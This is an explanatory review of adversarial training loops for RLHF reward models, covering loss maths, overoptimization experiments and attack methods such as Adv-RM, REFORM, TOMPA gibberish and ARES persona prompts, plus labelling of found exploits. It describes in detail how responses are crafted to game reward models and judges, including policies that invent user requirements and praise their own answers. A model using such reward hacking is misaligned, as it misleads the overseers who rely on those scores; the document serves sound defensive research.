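# Adversarial training loops for reward models: finding exploits, retraining on them and repeating

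## Why reward models get exploited and how the retraining loop works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give responses that people prefer. It relies on a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers first train the reward model on human choices between responses. They then train a language model, called the policy, to earn high scores from it. The reward model does the rating at this stage because people could not rate as many responses as the training requires.

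A reward model only approximates what people want, and policy training searches for responses that score highly, whether or not they are good. The search tends to find exploits, which are responses that the reward model ranks above better ones. An adversarial training loop deliberately searches for exploits, labels them, adds them to the reward model's training data, retrains the reward model and repeats the search. The main open question is whether repeating the loop ever produces a reward model that a policy cannot exploit, or only replaces old weaknesses with new ones.

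### From preference pairs to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Anthropic collected such pairs for helpfulness by having crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a language model and pick the better of two replies at every turn, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022).

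The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by the results of pairwise contests. It ties the probability that people prefer response A to response B to the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset:

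loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which gives a predicted probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. If the two scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the predicted probability, so it is more than twice as large for the wrongly ranked pair (0.69) as for the correctly ranked one (0.31). A pair that the model ranks correctly by 5 points has a loss of only 0.007, so training on it barely changes the model.

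The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every response to that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a response can only be overrated relative to another response. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines a successful attack in these relative terms. The reward model must rank one response above another when the gold reward (the score that an experiment treats as true quality) ranks them the other way round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true ordering.

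### Why policy training leaves the reward model's data behind

Policy training maximizes the following quantity over the policy's own responses to a set of prompts:

average score − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the starting policy, a language model that developers have usually already fine-tuned on example responses. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far π has moved from π₀, and λ sets the penalty per nat. This penalty is often very small. Bai and colleagues used λ = 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed under 100 nats, so the total penalty came to less than a tenth of a point. They remarked that the penalty might be unnecessary.

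This objective has an exact solution, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses to simulate an ideal form of policy training. Under the best policy, each response's probability is its probability under the starting policy times e^(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This can make rare responses common. Suppose the starting policy writes an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, the exploit scores 3 points above everything else, and λ is 0.3. The exploit's probability is then multiplied by e^10, about 22,000, relative to other responses, and the optimized policy writes it 69% of the time. This raises the average score by 2.1 points and the penalty by 1.7.

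Two samples from the starting policy would almost certainly have missed that response, so no label for that prompt would have lowered its score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the general problem, in which training shifts the policy's distribution of responses away from the starting policy's and the reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything in its training data.

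Bai and colleagues saw the effect without new human labels. They split their preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, trained a policy against one and scored its responses with both. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one the policy was trained against gave higher scores than the other. They acknowledge that the test is lenient, because two reward models built from similar data can make the same mistakes. They attribute the problem to a shortage of data at the high end of the score range, where training pushes the policy's responses.

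### Overoptimization and the gold-reward experiments

Overoptimization is the stage of policy training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Tracking it with human raters is expensive because they have to judge responses at many points in the run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human raters with a second reward model, and most later experiments on overoptimization use their set-up.

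"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as chosen. The study trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs and kept the rest for validation. It then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score during training. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so their sizes reflect that period.

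Both scores start at zero, because the experimenters shifted each reward model so that the starting policy averaged zero. Plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence, the small model's score climbs in something close to a straight line and keeps climbing. The gold score climbs with it at first, then flattens, peaks and comes down. Two formulas fit the gold curve, with constants α and β that depend on the reward model:

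best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the peak loses the entire gain. The reinforcement learning curve bends downward more gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000.

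Several of their findings bear on retraining. Larger reward models had a smaller β and so declined later. More preference data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Four passes over the same data did no better than one, but a single pass over four times as much data did substantially better. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, halting the policy sooner along the same curve without raising it, although they warned that this result could depend on training settings.

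They also explained part of the shortfall by noise. If a score equals quality plus random error, selecting for high scores selects partly for error, so quality rises more slowly than the score. Under ordinary assumptions about the error, quality still rises, so noise alone doesn't explain a decline. They attributed the decline mainly to responses outside the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model learns to reward length and continues to do so well past the point where it helps. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

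This kind of simulation leaves out the gap between what labellers mark and what people want, but its results have broadly held up. Aouad and colleagues rebuilt it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach grew roughly with √log M, which rises by a factor of only 1.4 over this 500-fold increase in data. Plain log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Their theory assumes that pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, and they leave adaptive collection for later work. An adversarial loop drops this assumption because it picks pairs that the reward model gets wrong. This is the best reason to hope that a thousand exploits could improve a reward model more than another thousand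 ordinary comparisons.

### The loop, followed through one exploit

Bukharin and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a widely used open reward model, could give high scores to responses that just repeat the prompt. The following example round uses that flaw, with an invented prompt and scores.

1. Attack. The prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. An ordinary answer, "about six minutes", scores 1.1. The search turns up a response that repeats the question three times and scores 2.0.
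2. Label. A person, or a strong language model acting as judge, compares the two and picks the ordinary answer. This confirms the exploit and produces a preference pair, with the answer chosen and the repetition rejected.
3. Add to the data. The new pair goes in with the original preference data and with exploits from other prompts. The old pairs stay, since the reward model still has to rank ordinary responses.
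4. Retrain. Under the old scores the new pair has a predicted probability of 0.29 and a loss of 1.24, so it pushes hard. The retrained model gives the answer 1.0 and the repetition −1.5, which brings the probability to 0.92 and the loss to 0.08.
5. Test again. The search starts afresh against the retrained model. Repeating the prompt no longer pays. If the search now finds that an answer without punctuation scores well (a flaw Bukharin and colleagues found in a different reward model), the next round begins with that.

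The fifth step is easy to skip, but it is the most informative. A reward model retrained to reject repeated prompts may still overrate other things, and its accuracy on ordinary test pairs may not reveal them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model that was retrained on data aimed at the exploits found during policy training. The retrained model matched the original's average accuracy on the test set. But when the researchers trained a policy against it, quality as measured by a benchmark called MindEval again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, and the exploits were mostly different ones. This shows that one round of retraining is not always enough, though it doesn't show what a longer sequence of rounds would do.

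### Exploits found by accident and exploits found on purpose

The loop comes in two forms, which differ in the first step. In iterated RLHF, developers train an ordinary policy, collect new preferences on its responses and retrain the reward model. The new data contains exploits only if the policy happened to learn them. In adversarial training, developers start by building an attacker, which is a model or search procedure designed to find exploits.

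Iterated RLHF is the more common practice. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces it to work on summarization by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and to Bai and colleagues, who ran it on a roughly weekly cycle. In each cycle, Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, used it to collect new comparisons from crowdworkers, and trained new reward models and policies on the old and new data combined. They worried that RLHF would make the policy's output less varied and so narrow the data, so they deployed several snapshots from different stages of training at once.

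To check that the gain did not come simply from having more data, they compared two runs trained on about the same amount. One used about 44,000 comparisons from their early models. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and 15,000 from the iterated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data. Even with fresh data, though, their ratings of the iterated policies did not match the reward models' predictions.

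Gao and colleagues calculated how much such rounds should raise the final gold score if α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances add up. Splitting a run of total distance d into k equal rounds replaces log d with log(d/k) in the reinforcement learning formula, which adds β · d · log k to the score. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. The α term does not change, so adding rounds does not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from noise. They expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short, and later experiments by Wolf and colleagues did find diminishing gains, with some overoptimization left after four rounds.

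The adversarial form is an older idea. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) pointed out that the learning system actively searches for ways to get reward, while the reward function is fixed and cannot respond. It proposed making the reward function an agent as well, one that looks for situations the system rates highly and a human rates low. It compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and a second learns to detect them. The checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent earning the reward. The paper did not implement the proposal, and Bukharin and colleagues observe that relying on human annotators in the way it suggests would be costly and difficult.

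Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argued that a better reward model could in principle remove this kind of exploitation, but called whether this is feasible in practice "arguably one of the biggest open questions". It said reward models have some protection because an agent can't feed them any input it likes and has to bring the input about in its environment. This protection is much weaker with language models, because the reward model directly scores the text they write.

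A purpose-built attacker finds far more exploits than an ordinary policy does. In a simulated test, Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best quality. It produced exploits on about 8% of held-out prompts, while their attacker, Adv-RM, did so on all of them. The overtrained policy often wrote good responses with small oddities such as too much formatting. This is consistent with its training objective, which rewards high scores but gives nothing extra for bad responses. Where a good response already scores well, training does not push the policy to find an exploit.

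Ordinary policy training turns up fewer exploits, but they are all ones that policy training can reach. An attacker with a different objective may find flaws that no ordinary policy would ever hit, and labeling those may do little for the final model. The drawback of waiting for ordinary training to find an exploit is that a policy has already learned it by the time anyone labels it.

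## Searching for responses the reward model overrates

Good responses also score highly, so an attacker searching for exploits needs some sign that a high-scoring response is bad, without a person reading every attempt. Search methods differ mainly in where that sign comes from. Adv-RM, the attacker that Bukharin and colleagues built, gets it from a second reward model. Other methods start from a response that people have already rejected, write responses with a language model trained to prefer bad answers, or garble the text until it is clearly not an answer.

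### How Adv-RM trains its attacker

Adv-RM scores every response with two reward models. R1 is the target, and R2 provides a score to compare with R1's. In the simulated experiments, the two models were trained on the same preference data and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. For attacks on published reward models, R2 was a different model altogether. Bukharin and colleagues rescaled both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a score of −2 means two standard deviations below average on either model.

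Separately trained reward models tend to disagree most about text unlike anything in their training data, and such text is often bad. Bukharin and colleagues therefore search for responses that R1 rates above average and on which the two models disagree strongly. They give R2's score a much larger weight than R1's, so that the search favours responses that R2 rates very low. Otherwise, the search could select responses that both models like to different degrees, which are probably just good answers.

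The attacker itself is a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reinforcement learning trains to maximize this reward:

R1 − λ · R2, if R1 is above the threshold T

R1 − C, otherwise

T is the average R1 score of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12. C is a penalty meant to make every response below the threshold worth less than any response above it. Their appendix gives C as −25, but the formula subtracts C, so that value would add 25 points to every response below the threshold. The intended value must be 25.

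The following example uses λ = 10 and T = 0, with invented scores.

| Response | R1 | R2 | Reward for an ordinary policy | Reward for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| B | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | −22 |
| C | −0.2 | any value | −0.2 | −25.2 |

Ordinary policy training would favour B, which both models rate highly. The attacker's training favours A, which R1 scores only slightly above average and R2 scores far below average. Response C misses the threshold, so R2 doesn't affect its reward. The reward still rises with R1, so an attacker whose early attempts all miss the threshold can learn to improve.

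A penalty of 25 almost guarantees the intended order, but a response that scores 3 on both models earns −27, less than C does. This misordering probably does little harm, because scores that high on R2 are rare and neither response is an exploit.

The training algorithm, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), has the attacker write four responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the other three. Suppose the four are A, B and two copies of C. A scores 44.6 points above the average of the others, so training makes it much more likely. B scores 12 points below its average, which includes A, so training makes it less likely even though it scored higher than both copies of C. Over many prompts, this pushes R1 up and R2 down. A filter then keeps only responses that are above the threshold and whose R1 − λ · R2 is more than 1.96 standard deviations above what is usual for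 the starting policy. The method later uses the same gap in place of a human label.

### How often the attack succeeds

In simulation, the target reward model and the gold reward can rank two almost equally good responses in opposite orders by chance. Bukharin and colleagues therefore added a strict criterion that a response must score above the starting policy's average on R1 and more than 1.96 standard deviations below that policy's average on the gold reward. They describe the gold-reward cutoff as the bottom 5% of the starting policy's responses. In a normal distribution, only 2.5% of values fall that far below the mean, and the 5% figure counts both tails, so the test is stricter than their description suggests.

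In the simulated experiment, the reward models under attack had 8 billion parameters, and a reward model with 70 billion supplied the gold reward. Adv-RM made four attempts on each of 128 prompts and submitted the one with the largest value of R1 − λ · R2. It succeeded on 99% of the training prompts and 100% of the test prompts. Under the strict criterion, those rates were 93% and 100%. The over-trained ordinary policy had a success rate of about 8%, which fell to 3% on training prompts and 1% on test prompts under the strict criterion.

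They then attacked three published reward models that at the time ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark of accuracy on preference pairs. Four annotators compared 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models also judged a larger set. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM, human judgement | Over-trained policy, human judgement | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge |
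|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 20 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 24 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 18 | 76 | 82 |

The human results have standard errors of 5 to 6 points wherever the rate is below 100%, so the difference between 83% and 79% means little. The gap between Adv-RM and the over-trained policy is far too large to be chance. Llama 405B's 24% on the 70-billion-parameter model is the one odd figure, since people found more than three times as many successes there. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the exploits may fool judge models too. A judge could plausibly overlook the exploit they report for that reward model, which is nonsense in the middle of a long text. The judge models also faced a stricter rule, since their preference counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses swapped places.

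The exploits differed from one reward model to the next. The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, for instance, was the one that overrated unpunctuated answers. Exploits found against the Skywork model transferred only weakly, and none transferred between the two Nemotron models, although the same company had built both. Developers therefore have to attack each reward model separately instead of using one standard list of exploits to repair them all.

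### Why the threshold and the unequal weights matter

Bukharin and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the strict success rate on the training prompts. The full method reached 92.9%. The rate fell to 73.3% without the final filter, to 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold.

The scores in the earlier example suggest why. With equal weights, response A gets 2.5 points. A response that scores 5 on R1 and 2 on R2 gets 3 points, so training favors it over A, even though both reward models score it highly and it is probably good. With λ = 10, it gets −15. With λ = 10 but no threshold, a response that scores −3 on R1 and −4 on R2 gets 37 points, compared with A's 20.5. But R1 already rates that response as bad, so it reveals no flaw. Lowering R2 by one point adds ten times as much to the total as raising R1 by one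 point, so the attacker's easiest course is to write text that both models score low.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that even the full method can only find exploits on which the two reward models disagree. If both models overrate long answers, R2 gives a long but empty answer a high score, and training steers the attacker away from it. This problem is especially likely in the simulated experiments, where R1 and R2 learned from the same data and so probably share its biases. A second reward model trained on different data should share fewer mistakes with the first, but reward models often learn from overlapping public datasets.

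### Steering a language model towards exploits as it writes

Training Adv-RM's attacker takes a full reinforcement learning run. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), avoids that run by steering a language model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pathmanathan and Huang train this model on preference data with the chosen and rejected labels swapped, so it tends to write the kind of answer that people rejected. REFORM relies on that tendency as its sign that a response is bad.

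At each step this flipped policy proposes its five most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the response so far with each of the five added, and REFORM picks the token that maximizes

r(prompt, response so far + token) + α · log π⁻(token)

Here r is the reward model's score, π⁻ is the probability under the flipped policy, and α sets how much fluency counts. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and reward scores of 1.0, 1.4 and 2.5. With α = 0.5, the totals are 0.65, 0.60 and 1.35, so the rule picks the third token, the least likely of the three. With α = 2, the totals are −0.39, −1.82 and −2.11, so it picks the first. The search therefore finds higher scores when α is small, but it produces stranger text.

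Reward models are trained on complete responses, so the score of a fragment only roughly predicts the score of the finished text. Pathmanathan and Huang score fragments anyway because considering every possible ending would be infeasible, and earlier work had found that this worked well enough in practice. The code in their appendix also follows the formula only loosely. It converts the scores into probabilities, adds the policy's probabilities and samples from the result, so it does not always choose the top-ranked token.

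REFORM can also find good responses that the reward model underrates, by steering an ordinary, well-behaved policy towards low scores. For this case, the rule printed in the paper minimizes the score plus α times the log-probability, which would favour unlikely tokens. The code negates only the score, so it still favours likely tokens, and this must be the intended rule. Underrated good responses are useful to the loop because the reward model ranks some worse responses above them.

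One prompt in REFORM's data asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The reward model gave 0.73 to an answer that suggested dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamins, and −3.56 to a rambling, misspelled refusal that REFORM had written. The reward model also overrated a badly spelled answer about stealing personal data, which scored 6.03, while the response that the dataset marks as chosen scored 3.38. But the chosen response also explains how to steal the data, so a preference pair built from these two would teach the reward model to prefer one harmful answer to another. REFORM relies on the preference data to identify bad responses, so its judgments are only as reliable as that data.

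Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with attribute-based prompting, in which a strong language model rewrites a response to make it better or worse in one named respect. Attribute-based prompting needs a list of attributes that might affect the reward model's scores. They tested both methods on 512 examples from each of two safety datasets, measuring how often the new response reversed the reward model's ranking, how readable it was, and whether Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 agreed that it was still good or still bad. REFORM was better at finding good responses that the reward model underrated, but the two methods did about equally well at finding bad responses that it overrated. REFORM missed some of these bad responses because it considered only five tokens at a time. Considering ten or more would have found more of them but made the text less readable, so they kept five to avoid putting meaningless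 responses into the training data.

Policy training steers the policy toward bad responses that the reward model overrates, so the tie on those responses weakens the case for guided decoding. Its remaining advantage is that it doesn't require guessing the attributes or paying for calls to a larger model.

### Editing a response that people have rejected

A simpler way to be sure a response is bad is to start with one that people have already rejected. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edit such a response until the reward model scores it above the one they preferred. They tried three kinds of edit. The crudest inserts, deletes or swaps characters and words. Another uses a language model to suggest words that fit the context. The third, HotFlip, uses the reward model's gradients to estimate which replacement token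 would raise the score most, so it needs access to the reward model's weights.

At each step, the search tries 16 edits to each of 16 versions of the response and keeps the best 16 results, for up to 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues ran it on 100 prompts with three rejected responses each, against a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Crude edits succeeded 93% of the time, gradient-guided edits 95% and context-fitting words 99%. Context-fitting words also needed fewer steps, about 49 on average compared with 90 to 100 for the other two, so access to the gradients brought no advantage over them. With 256 edits scored per step, each response took roughly 12,000 to 25,000 scores.

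Bukharin and colleagues had much less success with word edits. Their version, TextFooler, swaps words for synonyms. It succeeded on 19% of test prompts in simulation and on none under the strict criterion. This is partly because they searched less, generating at most 100 variants per response. Tamber and colleagues report that reward models look misleadingly robust when the search is small. TextFooler also had a different starting point. It edited a response from the starting policy and mostly preserved its meaning, so the gold reward rarely fell enough to contradict R1.

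The scoring also differs, because Tamber and colleagues did not check the edited text against a gold reward. They assumed that a rejected response stays worse than the chosen one after the edits. This assumption is reasonable for typos and random swaps, but less certain when a language model has picked dozens of replacements to fit the context.

When Tamber and colleagues instead attacked the same reward model by inserting an unrelated sentence into a good response, the score rose only 2.3% of the time. Developers who try only one kind of attack may therefore overestimate or underestimate a reward model's robustness.

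### Attackers from 2026 that search beyond ordinary responses

Adv-RM's attacker writes text that people can mostly read. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. In its method, TOMPA, a language model writes a response, and a fixed mapping then replaces every token with another. In one version, the mapping is a random reshuffling of the vocabulary. The target reward model scores the resulting nonsense, and reinforcement learning trains the attacker on that score alone. TOMPA needs no second reward model, because the mapping itself makes the text bad.

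Zhang and colleagues attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. Answers written by GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average. After training, the reshuffled gibberish averaged 43.8, and all 800 responses in the test beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never beat GPT-5's answer, and reshuffled text from the untrained attacker averaged −18.2. The high scores therefore depended on particular patterns that training had to find, and these patterns were fragile. When the researchers cut short the responses from a second version of the mapping, the average score was about 7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's, and jumped above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

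Ordinary policy training would probably never run into such text. Under the formula for ideal policy training given earlier, with λ (there the weight on the KL penalty) at 0.3, a lead of 26 points multiplies a response's probability by about 10^38. Even if the starting policy gave each token of the gibberish a generous one-in-a-thousand chance, it would write all 2,048 of them with a probability of 10^−6144, so the KL penalty easily keeps the gibberish out. At λ = 0.001, the value Bai and colleagues used, the multiplier would be about 10^11,400 and the ideal policy would write gibberish. A real policy still would not get there directly, because training can only reinforce responses that the policy actually writes.

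*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches over prompts as well as responses. The prompt matters because a reward model may correctly score responses to a request for weapons instructions but fail when the same request comes from a supposed forensic expert preparing courtroom testimony. ARES builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. A language model with its safety training removed turns these into a request and writes one harmful and one safe response to it. If the target reward model scores the harmful response too highly, the search has found an exploit, and the two responses already form a preference pair for retraining.

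ARES then adjusts what it tries next. Each component has a weight that sets how often the search picks it, and a success multiplies the weight by

1 + 0.2 · (harm rating / 5) + 0.2 · min(reward score / 40, 1)

A judge model rates the harm of the policy's own response from 0 to 5. A rating of 5 and a reward score of 20 raise the component's weight by 30%. ARES also raises the weight of the component's whole category, so that related topics or personas get more attempts, and caps each component's weight at 0.15 before rescaling. Liang and colleagues found that the weights adapted too slowly with a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.2, while 0.3 risked narrowing the search to a few components. The attacker needs no training of its own, but it can only combine components that its designers listed.

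Two other methods look for a description of the flaw before looking for more examples of it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for how one reward model had scored 50 pairs of responses, tested the explanations on altered responses and narrowed them to six candidate flaws, including overrating redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. *BiasScope* (2026), which works on judge models, alters responses to trigger known biases, has the judge explain its mistakes, and uses a second language model to identify new biases in the explanations. Both methods can give developers a readable hypothesis to test on new examples, but they are unlikely to describe the token patterns that TOMPA found.

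### What each search costs and which exploits it reaches

The published success rates are not directly comparable because the papers verified exploits differently. Bukharin and colleagues required confirmation from a gold reward or a judge that the exploit was worse, Zhang and colleagues compared scores with GPT-5's answers, and Tamber and colleagues relied on the original human label. The methods' resource use and requirements are easier to compare.

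| Search method | What it needs | Main cost | Exploits it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM's trained attacker | Scores from the target and a second reward model | 192 GPU-hours to train an attacker, then a few samples per prompt | Mostly readable text on which the two reward models disagree |
| TOMPA's trained attacker | Scores from the target only | A reinforcement learning run on 10,000 prompts | Gibberish |
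| REFORM's guided decoding | Scores for unfinished responses and a policy trained on flipped preferences | Five scores for every token written | Overrated bad answers and underrated good ones, often misspelled |
| Word and token edits | Scores, plus gradients for HotFlip | About 12,000 to 25,000 scores per response | Rejected answers with typos and swapped words |
| Over-training the policy | Scores from the target only | Three times the usual number of training steps | Flaws that policy training can reach |

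Adv-RM uses 192 GPU-hours, as much as training an ordinary policy in the same experiments. Most of that compute goes to training the attacker once per round, after which it can write exploits with little compute. Guided decoding and edits need little or no attacker training but require new computation for every exploit, so they suit a small repair set better than a search across tens of thousands of prompts. Most of these methods need only scores, so an outsider with paid access to a reward model could run them as well as its developers could.

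When developers over-train the policy instead, training is much more likely to pick up an exploit that the policy often writes by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates how often a trick will be rewarded by multiplying how often the policy writes it by how often the judge model accepts it. A trick that the researchers planted in 4% of responses, and that the judge accepted 10% of the time, would earn about one reward per training step, or 300 over a 300-step run. Another judge, which they had engineered to have a flaw, was exploited at about this scale. These figures imply around 250 responses per step, so a trick that the policy writes once in 10,000 responses would appear only seven or eight times in the whole run. Over-training therefore works well for finding common exploits but can easily miss rare ones, which a longer run or a different starting policy might still reveal.

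ARES partly checks whether an exploit matters by also sending each prompt to the policy. If the reward model overrates the prepared harmful response but the policy answers safely, the flaw may never affect training. If the policy writes something harmful and the reward model scores it highly, training would reinforce it straight away. Liang and colleagues use both kinds of case to repair the reward model, but add only prompts from the second kind to the set on which they retrain the policy.

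Ordinary training can also find exploits that Adv-RM's objective would steer its attacker away from. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a policy trained against a judge model that compares pairs of answers. The policy learned to add requirements to the user's request, satisfy them in its own answer and repeatedly praise the result. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, often treated the added requirements as the user's own and preferred those answers. A second evaluator with the same weakness would give such a response a high R2 score, so Adv-RM's formula would give the attacker one of its lowest rewards for writing it.

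## Labelling the exploits and retraining the reward model

A search can return good answers that deserve their high scores as well as exploits, so each response needs a label before it goes into the training data. Labelling an exploit as the better response in a pair makes the existing flaw worse, and labelling a good answer as the worse response creates a new one. Retraining can't correct either mistake, because the label determines which response's score should rise.

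The label also has to come from outside the target reward model, because that model by definition ranks every exploit wrongly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a variant that keeps updating the reward model's final layer during policy training, using labels built from the reward model's own scores. The variant did only slightly better than ordinary policy training, and the paper attributes the small size of the gain mainly to the source of the labels.

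### People, larger reward models and judge models

Human labels come closest to what the reward model is supposed to predict, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Pathmanathan and Huang cite labelling cost as their reason for generating labels automatically. Bukharin and colleagues had annotators compare 50 pairs for each attack method. That is enough to estimate a success rate, but they add roughly 1,000 pairs to the training data, 20 times as many.

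How often annotators make mistakes depends on the pair of responses. Annotators can easily see that repeating the question is worse than answering it, but they disagree more when two responses are close in quality or when they want different things from a response. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example of annotators who value emotional validation and choose the response that provides it even when the other one is better. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, are wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's annotators only 63% of the time.

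Wu also tested whether annotators notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people picked the better of two responses and then explained their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the one they had picked. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and their explanations for the rejected responses were about as long as their others and took about as much time to write. This suggests that asking annotators to justify their labels is a poor way to catch mistakes, though it doesn't mean that 91% of their original choices were wrong.

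Annotators can't spot some exploits by comparing a single pair of responses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a policy trained to counsel patients learned to start about 60% of its replies with "Okay", and a policy trained to write stories put "galactic" in almost all of them. An annotator comparing two replies has no reason to reject one for starting with "Okay". Annotators have to read many responses from the same policy together to catch this kind of exploit.

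A larger reward model can label pairs with much less work, since it only scores each response once, but it is not necessarily more robust. The gold reward in Bukharin and colleagues' simulation came from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, one of the three published models that their attacker exploited. Tamber and colleagues compared Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and inserting an unrelated sentence raised the score more often as the models got larger. A second reward model of any size is still useful if its flaws differ from the target's.

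Developers can instruct a judge model to watch for irrelevant text, for example, but each comparison takes more compute than scoring with a reward model. Running each comparison in both orders, as Bukharin and colleagues did, doubles that compute. Judges can also be exploited. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding the word "Solution", or even a single colon, led judges to give high scores regardless of the answer's quality.

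Judges also often abandon their choices when challenged. When Wu pushed back in a second turn, the median model among 13 did so 91% of the time. Asking a judge to reconsider may therefore produce a less reliable label than its first answer.

The choice of judge can greatly change the training data. Suppose developers had 1,000 pairs from the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and kept only those the judge confirmed as exploits. At the success rates given earlier, human judges would confirm 830, DeepSeek-R1 710 and Llama 405B 240. Assuming the human verdicts are right, Llama 405B would discard at least 590 real exploits. These would probably include the ones most convincing to language models, which are the most important for retraining the reward model. Forcing the judge to pick a winner every time would be worse, because some of these exploits would enter the data as the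 chosen response.

### Checkable answers and responses made to be bad

In mathematics and programming, a check of the answer can sometimes provide the label, but no comparable check exists for counselling or creative writing. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses ground-truth correctness to train a reward model that judges each step of a solution. A generator takes a correct step and tries to introduce an error that the reward model will miss. The label depends on whether the new step is actually correct, so the generator gains nothing from a harmless change. Such checks are easy to run and consistent, but checking only the final answer would approve a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

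Developers can also write responses that should be bad by construction. *RewardExplainer* starts with an ordinary preference pair and a feature that the reward model is suspected of wrongly favouring, such as prestigious-sounding language. It rewrites only the rejected response, changing it just enough to add that feature. The rejected response was already worse, and the rewrite shouldn't add anything of substance, so the original label should still hold. This takes one rewrite per pair. The main risk is that a rewrite meant to add redundant elaboration instead adds an explanation that the response needed.

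The reward model often learns least from the labels of this kind that are most likely to be correct. A response written for a different prompt is almost certainly a bad answer, but such responses never succeeded as attacks in Bukharin and colleagues' simulation. Random tokens also score poorly even before retraining. Because the reward model already ranks these pairs correctly, training on them can reduce the loss only slightly. The gibberish that TOMPA finds is just as easy to label and far more useful for training, but finding it requires a full search.

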